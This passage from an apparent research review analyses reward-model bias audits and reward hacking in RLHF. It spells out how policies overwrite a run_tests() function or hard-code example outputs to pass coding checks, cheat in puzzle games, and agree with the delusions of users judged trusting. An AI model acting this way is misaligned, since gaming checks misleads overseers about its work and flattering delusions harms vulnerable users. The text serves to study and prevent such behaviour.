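| Reward models scoring African American Language higher | 0 | 9 |
| No significant difference | 0 | 2 |

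Scores dropped more, and more consistently, on the machine-converted answers than on the human-written text, even though the conversion changed the dialect less. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on both collections. Conversion raised the average probability of African American Language in the answers from 0.06 to 0.10. In the human-written pairs, the probability was 0.19 for the mainstream versions and 0.39 for the originals. If the reward models penalized only the dialect, the penalty should be at least as large on the human-written text, which is more strongly dialectal. This suggests that the drop on the converted answers was partly due to the oddness of machine-converted text.

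Each comparison may also be biased toward the original text, because any awkwardness introduced by rewriting would lower the rewritten version's score. This would count against African American Language in the RewardBench items, where that version is the rewritten one, and against mainstream English in the human-written pairs, where the mainstream version is.

The human-written pairs also have problems. Reward models learn from answers to prompts, so it is unclear what their scores mean for a tweet with no prompt. The three largest effects in favor of African American Language also came from policies trained with DPO, not from trained reward models. Without the five DPO models, the effects range from −0.26 to 0.33. The safest conclusion is that the size of any penalty for the dialect itself is unknown, and that some reward models may not penalize it or may even favor it.

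Mire and colleagues also correlated each text's score with the classifier's estimate of how strongly it resembled African American Language. On the human-written collection, the correlation was negative for nine reward models, which they took as partial support for the results on converted text. But two of those nine had scored the African American Language version significantly higher in the paired comparison. The paired result is better evidence because a correlation across a whole collection also reflects differences in topic.

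A useful control would add typing errors to mainstream answers and measure how far their scores fall. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran a similar control on language models, not reward models. For nine of them, rewriting a text in African American Language changed the training gradient, the direction in which the text would push the model's weights, about as much as deleting 15% of its characters did. If typing errors lowered reward scores as much as dialect conversion does, we could learn little about dialect from Mire and colleagues' large effects.

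### Replies pushed toward mainstream English

In their last experiment, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the answer. All 17 reward models scored the answer in mainstream English higher, whether the prompt was in African American Language (effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85, average 0.57) or in mainstream English (0.39 to 0.96, average 0.62). The user's dialect therefore made almost no difference to which answer scored higher.

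This result matters more for optimization than the other score comparisons, because a policy can choose the dialect of its reply but not of the prompt. A policy that sometimes replied in African American Language would earn more reward by switching to mainstream English. But the African American Language replies are still converted text, so their lower scores may partly reflect unnatural wording rather than dialect. Settling this would require replies written by speakers of the dialect.

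It is also unclear whether such a switch would harm users. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. They also cite research on speakers who are frustrated because they feel they must change how they write to get good results from a system. If most users prefer mainstream replies, a reward model that favors those replies is tracking true reward.

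### One answer, two versions of the question

Elle did the reverse, keeping the answer fixed and changing the dialect of the prompt. The material was 1,200 reasoning problems, each in standard English and in African American Language, with the correct answer attached. Ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters scored that answer after each version of the problem. For problem $i$, the gap is

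$$\Delta r_i = \hat r(x_i^{\text{standard}}, y_i) - \hat r(x_i^{\text{dialect}}, y_i)$$

The average gap changed sign with the task. A positive gap means higher scores after the standard prompt. The gap was +0.43 for algorithm problems, +0.04 for mathematics (not significant), −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The sign also differed between reward models. The research institute Ai2 trained two reward models from the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and their average gaps were +0.41 and −0.19.

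Elle argues that the gap should be zero if a reward model scores only meaning, but the two versions of a problem can have different prompt offsets even in a reward model that ranks every set of answers perfectly. Since each problem comes with only one answer, the experiment can't separate an offset from a bias that would affect training. The task averages also pool raw scores from reward models with very different scales, so the models with the widest scales influence the averages most.

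A small change to the design would fix the main problem. The auditor could score a correct answer $y^+$ and a wrong answer $y^-$ after each version of the prompt and compare the margins:

$$\big[\hat r(x^{\text{standard}}, y^+) - \hat r(x^{\text{standard}}, y^-)\big] - \big[\hat r(x^{\text{dialect}}, y^+) - \hat r(x^{\text{dialect}}, y^-)\big]$$

The offsets cancel inside each bracket. A positive result would mean the reward model separates right from wrong answers less clearly when the user writes in the dialect.

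Elle also scored single tokens as answers to one fixed question, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" On average, tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than tokens that occurred only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The prompt is the same for every token, so offsets cancel. But "lil" and "Calculate" don't mean the same thing, and neither is a sensible answer to the question. The result shows little more than that a reward model's scores for isolated words are a poor guide to its scores for whole texts.

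Elle's tests of language models may be more relevant to exploitation. All eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, were less accurate overall when the problems were in African American Language, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. The dialect therefore makes problems somewhat harder for the policy, and policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments exploited the judges only on hard problems. The added difficulty could concentrate exploitation on prompts in African American Language even if the reward model treated the dialects identically, though nobody appears to have tested this.

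### When a group is also a subject

Dialect studies match texts by meaning, but Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoid this in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They point out that people from different groups ask different questions and rarely mention their group, so tests that change only a word like "he" or "she" miss much of real use. They define a reward model as fair if answers of equal quality get about the same average score for every group.

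To get answers of equal quality, the researchers used abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. Their "demographic groups" are eight occupations, such as physicist, economist and computer scientist, based on each paper's discipline, with 2,000 papers per group. Each prompt asks for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the answer is the paper's original abstract. Eight reward models scored these answers.

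Song and colleagues first ran an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. Its statistic, $F$, is about 1 when the groups don't differ. Here it ranged from 70 to 518, too high for the differences to be due to chance. With 16,000 abstracts, though, even modest differences produce a large $F$. When $F$ is converted to a share of variance, discipline accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores for the reward model with the lowest $F$ and about 18% for the one with the highest.

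They then calculated a normalized maximum group difference:

$$\frac{\max_g \bar r_g - \min_g \bar r_g}{\bar r}$$

where $\bar r_g$ is a group's average score and $\bar r$ the overall average. It ranged from about 10% to 263% in size. The two reward models that ranked highest on RewardBench had the smallest values, and Song and colleagues concluded that better reward models are also fairer.

That conclusion depends on where each reward model's scale has its zero. If two groups of equal size average 1 and 2, the normalized difference is 67%. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9%, although the ranking of answers stays the same. One reward model in the study had a value of −112%, which is possible only because its average score was negative. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which ranked first on RewardBench, had a normalized difference of only 12% but the second-highest $F$, at 428. Discipline explains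 about 16% of the variance in its scores, so by that measure it is among the most uneven of the eight across disciplines.

This benchmark groups prompts by academic discipline, so the effects of group and subject matter can't be separated, and it contains no information about the people who use a language model. Abstracts also differ in length, notation and style between fields, and expert-written abstracts may answer their titles better in some fields than in others. Across the disciplines, the averages for five of the other reward models had correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 with Nemotron's, but another model's had a correlation of −0.74. The shared pattern could come from similar training data, real differences between the abstracts, or both.

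Because each title has only one abstract, the benchmark has the same limitation as Elle's paired prompts. An auditor could fix this by adding a flawed version of each abstract, for example one with a false claim inserted, and comparing how often the reward model scores the original higher in each discipline. The benchmark would then be a good test for differences between topics, but not between demographic groups.

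### Whose preferences the scores reflect

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score each possible response to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle used a softmax function to turn the scores for each question into percentages, then compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Each softmax uses scores from only one question, so any offset shared by all responses to that question cancels.

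The choice of reward model mostly determined how closely the percentages matched people's answers overall. But the order of the groups was fairly consistent across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The percentages best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and poorly matched those of people with more extreme political views. Specifying which group the reward model should answer for made little difference.

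Some of this pattern could come from the method. If a reward model gives the same score to all five responses to a survey question, ordered from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the softmax assigns 20% to each. Elle's measure of agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, would then be 0.95 for a group whose answers split 15%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 15% across the scale, but 0.65 for a group with 70% at one end, 15% next to it and 5% on each of the others. A reward model with no preference among the responses would therefore appear closer to moderate groups. Comparing which responses score highest would avoid this problem.

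Elle's scores were mostly collected in 2024, but newer work suggests such leanings persist. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, and finds that differences in the values they reward come from the pretrained models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and quantity of preference data.

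Opinion research changes what exploitation means because, when two groups want different answers to the same prompt, the true reward for an answer depends on the group. Even if a reward model perfectly predicted the average person's choice, optimizing against it could make answers worse for a minority on every prompt. The loss would then be concentrated in a group of users, and no way of grouping the prompts would reveal it.

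Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, used 60 simulated raters to test how well a single reward model serves groups with different preferences. A third of the raters preferred short answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. A single reward model trained on all their choices agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the worst-served group 40.3%. Training separate reward models on clusters of similar raters raised overall agreement from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

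The experiment is too small to prove much. A quarter of the 971 comparisons were kept for testing, or about 80 per group if the split was even. The gap between the best and worst groups is then only about two standard errors. Overall agreement was 46.9%, no better than guessing, so the single reward model had apparently learned nothing useful about the raters as a whole. Gopinadh and colleagues describe the best-served group as a majority, although they assigned 20 raters to each group. Their result still illustrates that conflicting preferences can cancel out when one reward model is fitted to all of them.

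Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found much larger effects by adding statements of identity to answers. They trained a reward model on a Reddit forum for legal advice, then had it compare two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman." and the other "I am a man." The copy with "I am a woman." won about 90% of the time. Either statement usually beat no statement, so part of the effect comes from having any personal opening. When the worse of two different answers began "I am a woman." and the better one had no opening, accuracy fell from 79% to 61%.

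These sentences describe whoever is answering, not the user, so the study doesn't show that women get worse answers. It identifies a feature that a policy could add to any answer to raise its score. An assistant rarely begins a reply to a legal question with "I am a woman," though, so a policy might never learn to do this in training.

### Which comparisons can bear on exploitation

Prompt offsets cancel only between answers to one prompt, so the audits differ in how much they reveal about exploitation.

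| Comparison | Same prompt? | Bearing on exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues: accuracy on converted pairs | Yes | Less reliable ranking, partly from odd wording |
| Mire and colleagues: scores of converted items | No, the prompt changes too | None by itself |
| Mire and colleagues: human-written pairs | Yes, but it is empty | Little, as the texts are not answers |
| Mire and colleagues: dialect of the reply | Yes | Pressure toward mainstream replies |
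| *The Dialect Tax*: one answer, two prompts | No | None by itself |
| *The Dialect Tax*: isolated tokens | Yes | Little, as the meanings differ |
| Song and colleagues: abstracts by discipline | No | None by itself |
| *Reward Model Perspectives*: survey responses | Yes | Pressure toward some groups' opinions |
| Gopinadh and colleagues: pooled preferences | Yes | Possible loss for groups with unusual tastes |
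| Kumar and colleagues: statements of identity | Yes | A feature that a policy could add |

Song and colleagues' results would still be a reason for concern if a team filtered scientific writing by raw score.

### Do the gaps grow under optimization?

None of these audits optimized a policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes a trait of the answers more common. They studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the formula holds for any trait an answer either has or lacks. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers to a prompt that have the trait. At the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, that share changes by

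$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's answers with and without the trait, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. The trait becomes more common when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, a few very highly scored answers can make that happen even if answers with the trait score lower on average.

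Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the same score gap can change a policy by very different amounts. Suppose a reply in mainstream English always scores one point more than the same reply in African American Language, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If a policy replies in African American Language 40% of the time before training, the share falls to 8% at the optimum. If it does so only 2% of the time, the share falls to 0.3%, a change that few users would notice. Predicting the effect of the dialect gap therefore requires knowing how often policies use the dialect before training, which Mire and colleagues did not measure.

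Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then compared the average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then split the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher and ran best-of-$n$ with a different language model. As $n$ increased, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others.

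This is direct evidence that the same optimization can hurt on some prompts and help on others. However, the prompts were grouped using the reward model's own scores, so some difference between the groups was to be expected. It is more informative that gaps measured on one language model's answers predicted what happened with another's. To identify which users or topics are most at risk, researchers would have to describe the harmed prompts in terms that don't depend on the reward model.

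The clearest evidence on demographic groups comes from image generation. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that rate how well an image fits its prompt or how much people would like it. They optimized images by repeatedly adjusting the generator's random starting noise in the direction that raised the score. In one experiment, the prompts named the subject's race and gender, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Optimizing for the reward model PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

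The study by Abdel Magid and colleagues comes close to a full test for concentrated exploitation. It had no full measure of true quality, but someone who asks for a woman holding a cellphone is not asking for a sexual image, so it is fair to count these changes as harm.

In another experiment, the prompts didn't mention race, and the starting images showed people of different races. After optimization with two reward models, a classifier labelled most of the initially non-White subjects as White (76% with ImageReward and 89% with HPS). Subjects who started as White nearly always stayed White. When the researchers minimized the score instead, non-White subjects were more likely to keep their original classification, which suggests that the scores themselves caused the shift.

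Abdel Magid and colleagues also audited fixed images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. ImageReward and HPS gave their highest scores to images of White people, even with unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". This audit, which held the prompt fixed, correctly indicated the direction of optimization. Such a prediction is unusually likely to hold here because the method follows the reward model's gradient for each image and can change a face step by step. A language model is trained on whole sampled answers, so training may not reinforce features that the policy almost never produces.

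## Training runs scored prompt by prompt

Following a policy through training shows which reward model errors it learns to exploit. Few studies publish both the proxy reward and an estimate of the true reward for each prompt at successive checkpoints. The study that comes closest to this using a learned reward model is very small.

### Sixty-four prompts at successive checkpoints

Abahana trained policies about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model tiny by today's standards. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations. At each checkpoint the policy answered the same 64 prompts, and two LLM judges (by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini) rated the helpfulness of every answer from 1 to 10.

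The unit of analysis is a transition, which compares the answers to one prompt at two neighboring checkpoints. A transition counts as exploitation if the reward model's score rises and the Claude judge's rating falls. In one example, a user wanted advice on tax software. The policy first named H&R Block and TurboTax, but 200 training steps later it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model's score rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

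There were 1,920 transitions, 30 for each prompt, and 127 of them counted as exploitation. The rate varied a lot with the training setup:

| Training setup | Transitions | Exploitation events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no KL penalty ("aggressive") | 256 | 37 | 14.5% |
| The same, with a small uncertainty penalty | 256 | 29 | 11.3% |
| The same, with a larger uncertainty penalty | 256 | 28 | 10.9% |
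| PPO, KL penalty 0.03 | 128 | 12 | 9.4% |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.001 | 256 | 19 | 7.4% |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.01 | 128 | 1 | 0.8% |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.005 | 128 | 1 | 0.8% |
| DPO and supervised reference policies | 512 | 0 | 0% |

The uncertainty penalty lowers the reward for answers that the reward model is unsure about. It seems to have helped a little, but the difference could be due to chance. Strengthening the KL penalty did not steadily reduce exploitation, since far more events occurred at the strongest penalty in the table than at the next two. Abahana did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be specific to individual runs.

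In 3 of the 12 settings, checkpoint averages showed no exploitation, but there were 19, 12 and 1 exploitation events on individual prompts.

### Whether the events gather on certain prompts

Abahana goes further and argues that the failures concentrate on a subset of prompts. Its evidence is that 38 of the 64 prompts had at least two events and the worst prompt had five, but the paper doesn't compare these numbers with what chance would produce.

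The published totals are 127 events in 1,920 transitions, or 6.6%. If every transition had this risk, the number of events on a prompt would follow a binomial distribution with 30 trials.

| | Predicted by equal risk | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more events | 38 | 38 |
| Prompts with six or more events | About 1 | 0 |
| Events on the six worst prompts | About 28 | At most 30 |

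The last row follows from the maximum of five events per prompt, since six prompts can then have at most 30. That is 24% of the events on 9% of the prompts, about what we would expect if every prompt had the same risk. Using a separate rate for each training setup hardly changes the predictions, because every prompt went through the same setups.

The counts can't rule out mild concentration. If half the prompts had three times the risk of the other half, there would still be about a 10% chance that no prompt had six events. Neighboring transitions also share a checkpoint, so a rating that has just fallen is less likely to fall again. This spreads events more evenly across prompts and could mask a real difference between them. But if a few prompts were responsible for most of the exploitation, they would have stood out clearly, and none did.

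It's also doubtful how many of the 127 events reflect exploitation at all. The reward and the Claude judge's rating both changed in 448 transitions:

| | Rating rose | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rose | 100 | 127 |
| Reward fell | 122 | 99 |

If reward and rating had moved independently, about 115 transitions would have combined a rising reward with a falling rating. The actual count was only 12 higher. This reflects poorly on the reward model, whose score should rise and fall with quality, but it also means that random movement would have produced most of these transitions without any optimization.

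Each judge rated each answer only once, so the ratings could easily have moved by chance. The labels are also fragile. In Abahana's checks, ignoring changes smaller than 0.2 cuts the count from 127 events to 86. In 15 of the 127 events, the second judge's rating rose while the first one's fell.

Noise may also explain the results of the paper's early-warning model, which predicted exploitation from information available before a transition. Given one transition with exploitation and one without, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time. Its strongest predictor was a high previous rating from the Claude judge, and a low previous reward also raised the predicted risk. Regression to the mean would produce both patterns. The test set also included prompts from the training set, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would predict exploitation on new prompts.

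So the averages hid individual events, but the counts show no concentration by prompt. A better study would sample several answers per prompt at each checkpoint and rely less on a single judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) addressed the reliance on one judge by training a policy against one verifier and evaluating it with a panel of three judges from different model families.

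### Five million prompts that didn't help

A much larger study is better evidence that exploitation is uneven, though it doesn't include the counts needed for a similar check. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance trained policies with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. Adding five million new prompts to an existing set of one million did not improve the policy. Its test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

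To find out why, they looked at the rewards on the new prompts. Their reward model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known solution. For other tasks, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model picks the best of several answers from the starting model.

About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should mean that the policy's answer was better than a carefully chosen reference answer. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Exploitation was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

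These scores can be compared between prompts more meaningfully than raw scores, because 0.5 is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt. But Shen and colleagues don't report how many answers they read, what share showed exploitation at each score, or whether the readers knew the scores. Regression to the mean would also produce some of this pattern. Shen and colleagues also don't say which topics the worst prompts came from, so the finding doesn't identify a particular group of prompts.

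Their remedy, which they call Pre-PPO, kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. They normalized the scores within each domain first, so that the selection wouldn't simply favor domains where scores run low. Then they added the selected prompts to the original million and trained again, this time starting with coding and mathematics. The table compares the result with training on the original million alone.

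| Policy and test | Original prompts | Both changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 | 1.1 |
| Larger, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 | 1.1 |
| Smaller, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 | 1.2 |
| Larger, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 | 1.4 |
| Larger, human evaluation | 64.4 | 67.6 | 3.2 |

The gain in the human evaluation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Prompt selection seems to have mattered more than the new order. On the harder test set, selection alone raised the larger policy's score by 1.1 points, and the new order added another 0.3. Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

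These results fit the idea that high-scoring prompts are the exploitable ones, but they would also fit if the policy simply had little left to learn from prompts where it already scores well. Shen and colleagues compared their selection with the original data and with larger selections, but not with a random tenth of the new prompts. Even that comparison wouldn't fully separate the two explanations without measuring exploitation on both sets of prompts throughout training.

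### Two meanings of "hard"

Shen and colleagues describe the low-scoring prompts as harder for the policy and less prone to exploitation. This seems to contradict two other results. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with LLM judges, exploitation appeared only on hard mathematics problems. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models each played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle ten times at each of five difficulty levels, with ways to cheat available. Most models cheated more often as the games got harder. These models weren't being trained, so the result is evidence about their existing tendencies.

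The studies disagree mostly because they define "hard" differently. In the games and the mathematics problems, a hard prompt is one that the model rarely solves honestly. In the ByteDance study, it is one where the policy's answers get low scores, so neither honest attempts nor tricks have scored well so far. A problem that the policy can't solve but has learned to fake a solution to is therefore hard by the first definition but easy by the second.

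A team that wants to avoid exploitation therefore has to be careful about how it defines difficulty when selecting problems. Choosing problems that the policy rarely solves could increase exploitation, while choosing problems with low rewards removes those where the policy has already exploited the reward model successfully. The policy may still learn to exploit the remaining problems later in training.

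### Why tasks with checkable answers held up

The clearest difference between groups of prompts in the ByteDance study comes from how the system graded the answers. Programs checked some answers, for example by running code against tests. For other tasks, the reward model compared the answer with a known solution. The remaining tasks, such as creative writing and role-play, had no known solution, so the reward model compared the answer with the reference chosen by the Bradley–Terry model.

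Test scores on the program-checked tasks rose throughout training. Scores on tasks with a known solution rose until about step 2,800, and scores on tasks without one rose until about step 2,100, after which they fell. The same kind of training therefore stopped helping at different times on different kinds of prompts, which an average over all tasks would obscure.

A policy can raise its score only by changing something the grader responds to. A program that runs code ignores confidence, length and polish, so changing these doesn't raise the score. A reward model given a known solution might still be swayed by style, but it can also detect a wrong final number. Without a known solution, it has to score the answer on overall impression. The reference answer doesn't help much, because another reward model chose it and may have the same biases.

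Shen and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. They sampled five answers to each prompt and measured the largest edit distance between any two, which is roughly how much text must change to turn one answer into the other. Without a known solution, the reward model gave clearly different scores only when the answers looked very different. Even similar-looking answers could get quite different scores when the reward model had a known solution or a program checked the answers. A mathematics grader should behave this way, since one wrong digit can make an otherwise good answer wrong.

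However, the type of grading varied with the type of task. Code had tests and creative writing didn't, so the study can't show whether creative writing is easier to exploit or merely harder to grade. To separate the two, researchers could train on the same mathematics problems with and without the known solutions. The paper also contradicts itself about mathematics. In one passage, mathematics is among the abilities that improved and then declined, but in another, both mathematics and coding improved steadily.

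A policy can still exploit an automatically checked reward if the program checks the wrong thing. In one experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy answered questions about charts and earned reward only for using the right format. Its reward increased 4.7-fold, but its accuracy increased only 1.1-fold. The paper also found that in some settings the gains in proxy reward came disproportionately from answers that exploited the reward. This doesn't show that exploitation was concentrated in particular prompts, because those answers could still be spread evenly over the prompts.

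### How a hack spreads between prompts

Deng and colleagues planted flaws in automatic checks on purpose and watched what happened over 325 training runs. They trained small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on nearly a thousand programming problems. There were two loopholes:

- In the "Overwrite" version, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. The policy could write its own version of that function, and the system would run it and accept the result.
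- In the "Lazy" version, the prompt showed a few example tests, and code that passed only those examples got full reward. The policy could simply write the expected outputs into the program.

An answer earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for either passing the full tests or exploiting the loophole. The proxy was therefore a flawed test harness, not a learned reward model with uneven errors, which limits how much the results show about reward models. But because the same kind of loophole was open on every problem, differences in exploitation between prompts come mainly from what the policy tends to write.

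Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. Policies that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset. The same starting policy could also reach it at very different times depending on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per prompt. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, had argued in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that hacking depends on the dynamics of training as well as on flaws in the reward, and these results support that claim.

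They then built a simulator, SimHack, that ignores the policy's weights and tracks three probabilities for each prompt: that an answer is correct, that it hacks, or that it does neither. At each step the simulator does the following:

1. It draws answers to the prompts in the current batch from these probabilities.
2. It gives each answer a weight $a_r$, equal to its reward minus the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation.
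3. It combines the weighted answers into a single signal and uses this to update the probabilities on every prompt, including those outside the batch.

The third step is where hacking can spread. Each prompt has a "sender" vector $u$ for each behavior, which describes how reinforcing that behavior on the prompt affects the policy. It also has "receiver" vectors $v$, which describe how strongly the prompt responds. Leaving out some refinements, the change in the log odds of hacking on prompt $i$ is

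$$b_i = v_i \cdot e, \qquad e = \frac{1}{m}\sum_r \frac{a_r}{n_r}\,u_r$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $n_r$ is the number of answers counted for answer $r$'s prompt, and $u_r$ is the sender vector for that prompt and behavior. If the sender vector for a hack on one problem points in the same direction as the receiver vector of another problem, rewarding the hack on the first makes hacking more likely on the second.

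The simulator learned these vectors from ten runs of the smaller model. It then predicted the typical onset in the larger model under eight training recipes, with an average error of 11%. Predictions from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate.

The simulator shows that a model in which hacking spreads between prompts can reproduce the real trajectories. Good predictions of the onset don't prove that the individual links between prompts are right, because the onset depends on the total amount of hacking, and many different sets of links could produce the same total.

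### The seed prompts

If hacking spreads, some prompts may do more than others to start it. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to estimate how much a reinforced hack on each prompt increased hacking on the others, and ranked the prompts by that estimate. They describe the top prompts as potential seeds.

The top prompt in the Lazy version asks for the number of ways to color a grid so that neighboring cells differ. The program in the example answer returns a hard-coded number for each of three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. The second prompt asks for the minimum number of steps to produce a string of a given length, and the program just returns the length. The third is about joining strings into a loop, and the program only reverses the strings.

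The frequency of hacks on these prompts does not explain why they ranked highest. At the start of training, most answers that passed only the examples were ordinary failed attempts. Blatant hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually became the dominant behavior. Counting suspicious answers before training would therefore have drawn attention mainly to the failed attempts rather than the hard-coding.

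The evidence for seeds is still indirect. Some prompts would rank highest even if all of them had similar influence, and the paper doesn't report how much more influence the top prompts have than typical ones. It also reports no training run without them. The obvious test would be to remove the 20 highest-ranked prompts in some runs and 20 random prompts in others, and see whether the onset comes later in the first set. If it didn't, the seeds might be an artifact of the simulator, or other prompts might have the same effect when the seeds are absent.

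Deng and colleagues tested different prompt orders. They used the simulator to choose four promising orders from a larger hand-designed set, and compared these with four simpler ones: random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last. In real training runs, onset came 96.6% later on average with the chosen orders. The policy also wrote slightly more correct programs before onset, a relative gain of 4.7%. These results come from fresh runs, so the difference isn't just a product of choosing the orders with the best predictions.

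Training on the easiest problems first, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many of the alternatives did. The researchers suggest that this order groups the hard problems at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. Sampling more answers per prompt also tended to make hacking start earlier, since it gives the policy more chances to find a rare hack.

All eight orders used the same pool of problems with the same loophole. They differed in which prompts the policy was trained on while it was still learning how to earn reward. A fixed risk for each prompt, which an audit might try to estimate, can't capture the effect of prompt order.

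### When the policy resists a loophole

Exploitation can also differ between groups of prompts because the policy is less inclined to use a loophole on some of them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* describes experiments in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the policy's instructions to increase the reward, while the policy's weights stay fixed. In one task, the policy answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Half contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and on those questions only the hinted answer earned reward.

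The researchers ran separate experiments with six types of hint: the user's opinion, an answer the assistant had supposedly given earlier, a black square next to one option, an answer field in metadata, grading code, and a message claiming to have obtained the answer without permission. With the best instructions for each type, the policy followed the hint 94% to 100% of the time.

Across all the runs, however, the policy exploited the reward notably less when the hint was a supposed earlier answer than with the other hints. The reward was just as easy to exploit, but the user's message there included the line "Don't anchor on your previous response". The optimized instructions conflicted with this by telling the policy to repeat the earlier answer, and the policy didn't always follow them.

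The researchers tested this explanation on one set of instructions. When they removed the line from the user's message, average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87 overall and reached 0.98 on the questions with hints. If accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the policy had been following the hint about 62% of the time before the change.

One line in the prompt made a difference of about 36 percentage points, although the reward hadn't changed. An audit of the reward would have found the six types equally exploitable. It's unclear whether the reluctance would persist under training that changes the weights, since such training can directly reinforce following the hint.

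### Where exploitation starts and where it ends up

If a hack spreads during training, where exploitation is concentrated depends on when it is measured. For example, the policy might first discover a hack in a group that makes up 5% of prompts, and the same hack might later work on almost all prompts.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate in the group | 60% | 95% |
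| Exploitation rate elsewhere | 1% | 80% |
| Overall rate | 4% | 81% |
| Group's share of all events | 76% | 6% |
| Concentration ratio | 15 | 1.2 |

Exploitation looks confined to 5% of the prompts at the early checkpoint but evenly spread in the final policy, so an auditor who saw only the final policy might never suspect the group where it began.

The maximum possible concentration ratio falls as exploitation becomes more common, because the ratio is a group's exploitation rate divided by the overall rate, and the group's rate can't exceed 100%. When half of all answers exploit the reward, which Deng and colleagues call onset, no group can have a ratio above 2. Ratios from two policies are therefore hard to compare unless their overall exploitation rates are similar.

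Hacks can also spread beyond the training prompts. *Countdown-Code* measured this with HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems that was not part of the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate on these problems rose from 4% to 41% after fine-tuning on example solutions and then reinforcement learning in the paper's own environment. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after the fine-tuning and 17% after the reinforcement learning. Removing the loophole from HumanEval's tests would not address the cause, because the models learned the behavior elsewhere.

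In both coding studies, the tricks earn reward on many prompts, so the reward doesn't discourage the policy from using them widely. The result can differ when a trick earns reward on one group of prompts but lowers it on others. In another task from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, such as being followed by the same black car. Summaries of past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI uncritically or was skeptical of it. The policy earned reward for agreeing with trusting users, but with skeptical users it had to give a sensible answer to earn reward.

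The best instructions told the policy to work out how trusting the user was, then to validate the beliefs of trusting users and gently correct skeptical ones. With these instructions, the policy agreed with the delusions of 92% of trusting users. Some other instructions with high exploitation rates told it to agree with everyone, which is easier to learn but loses reward on skeptical users.

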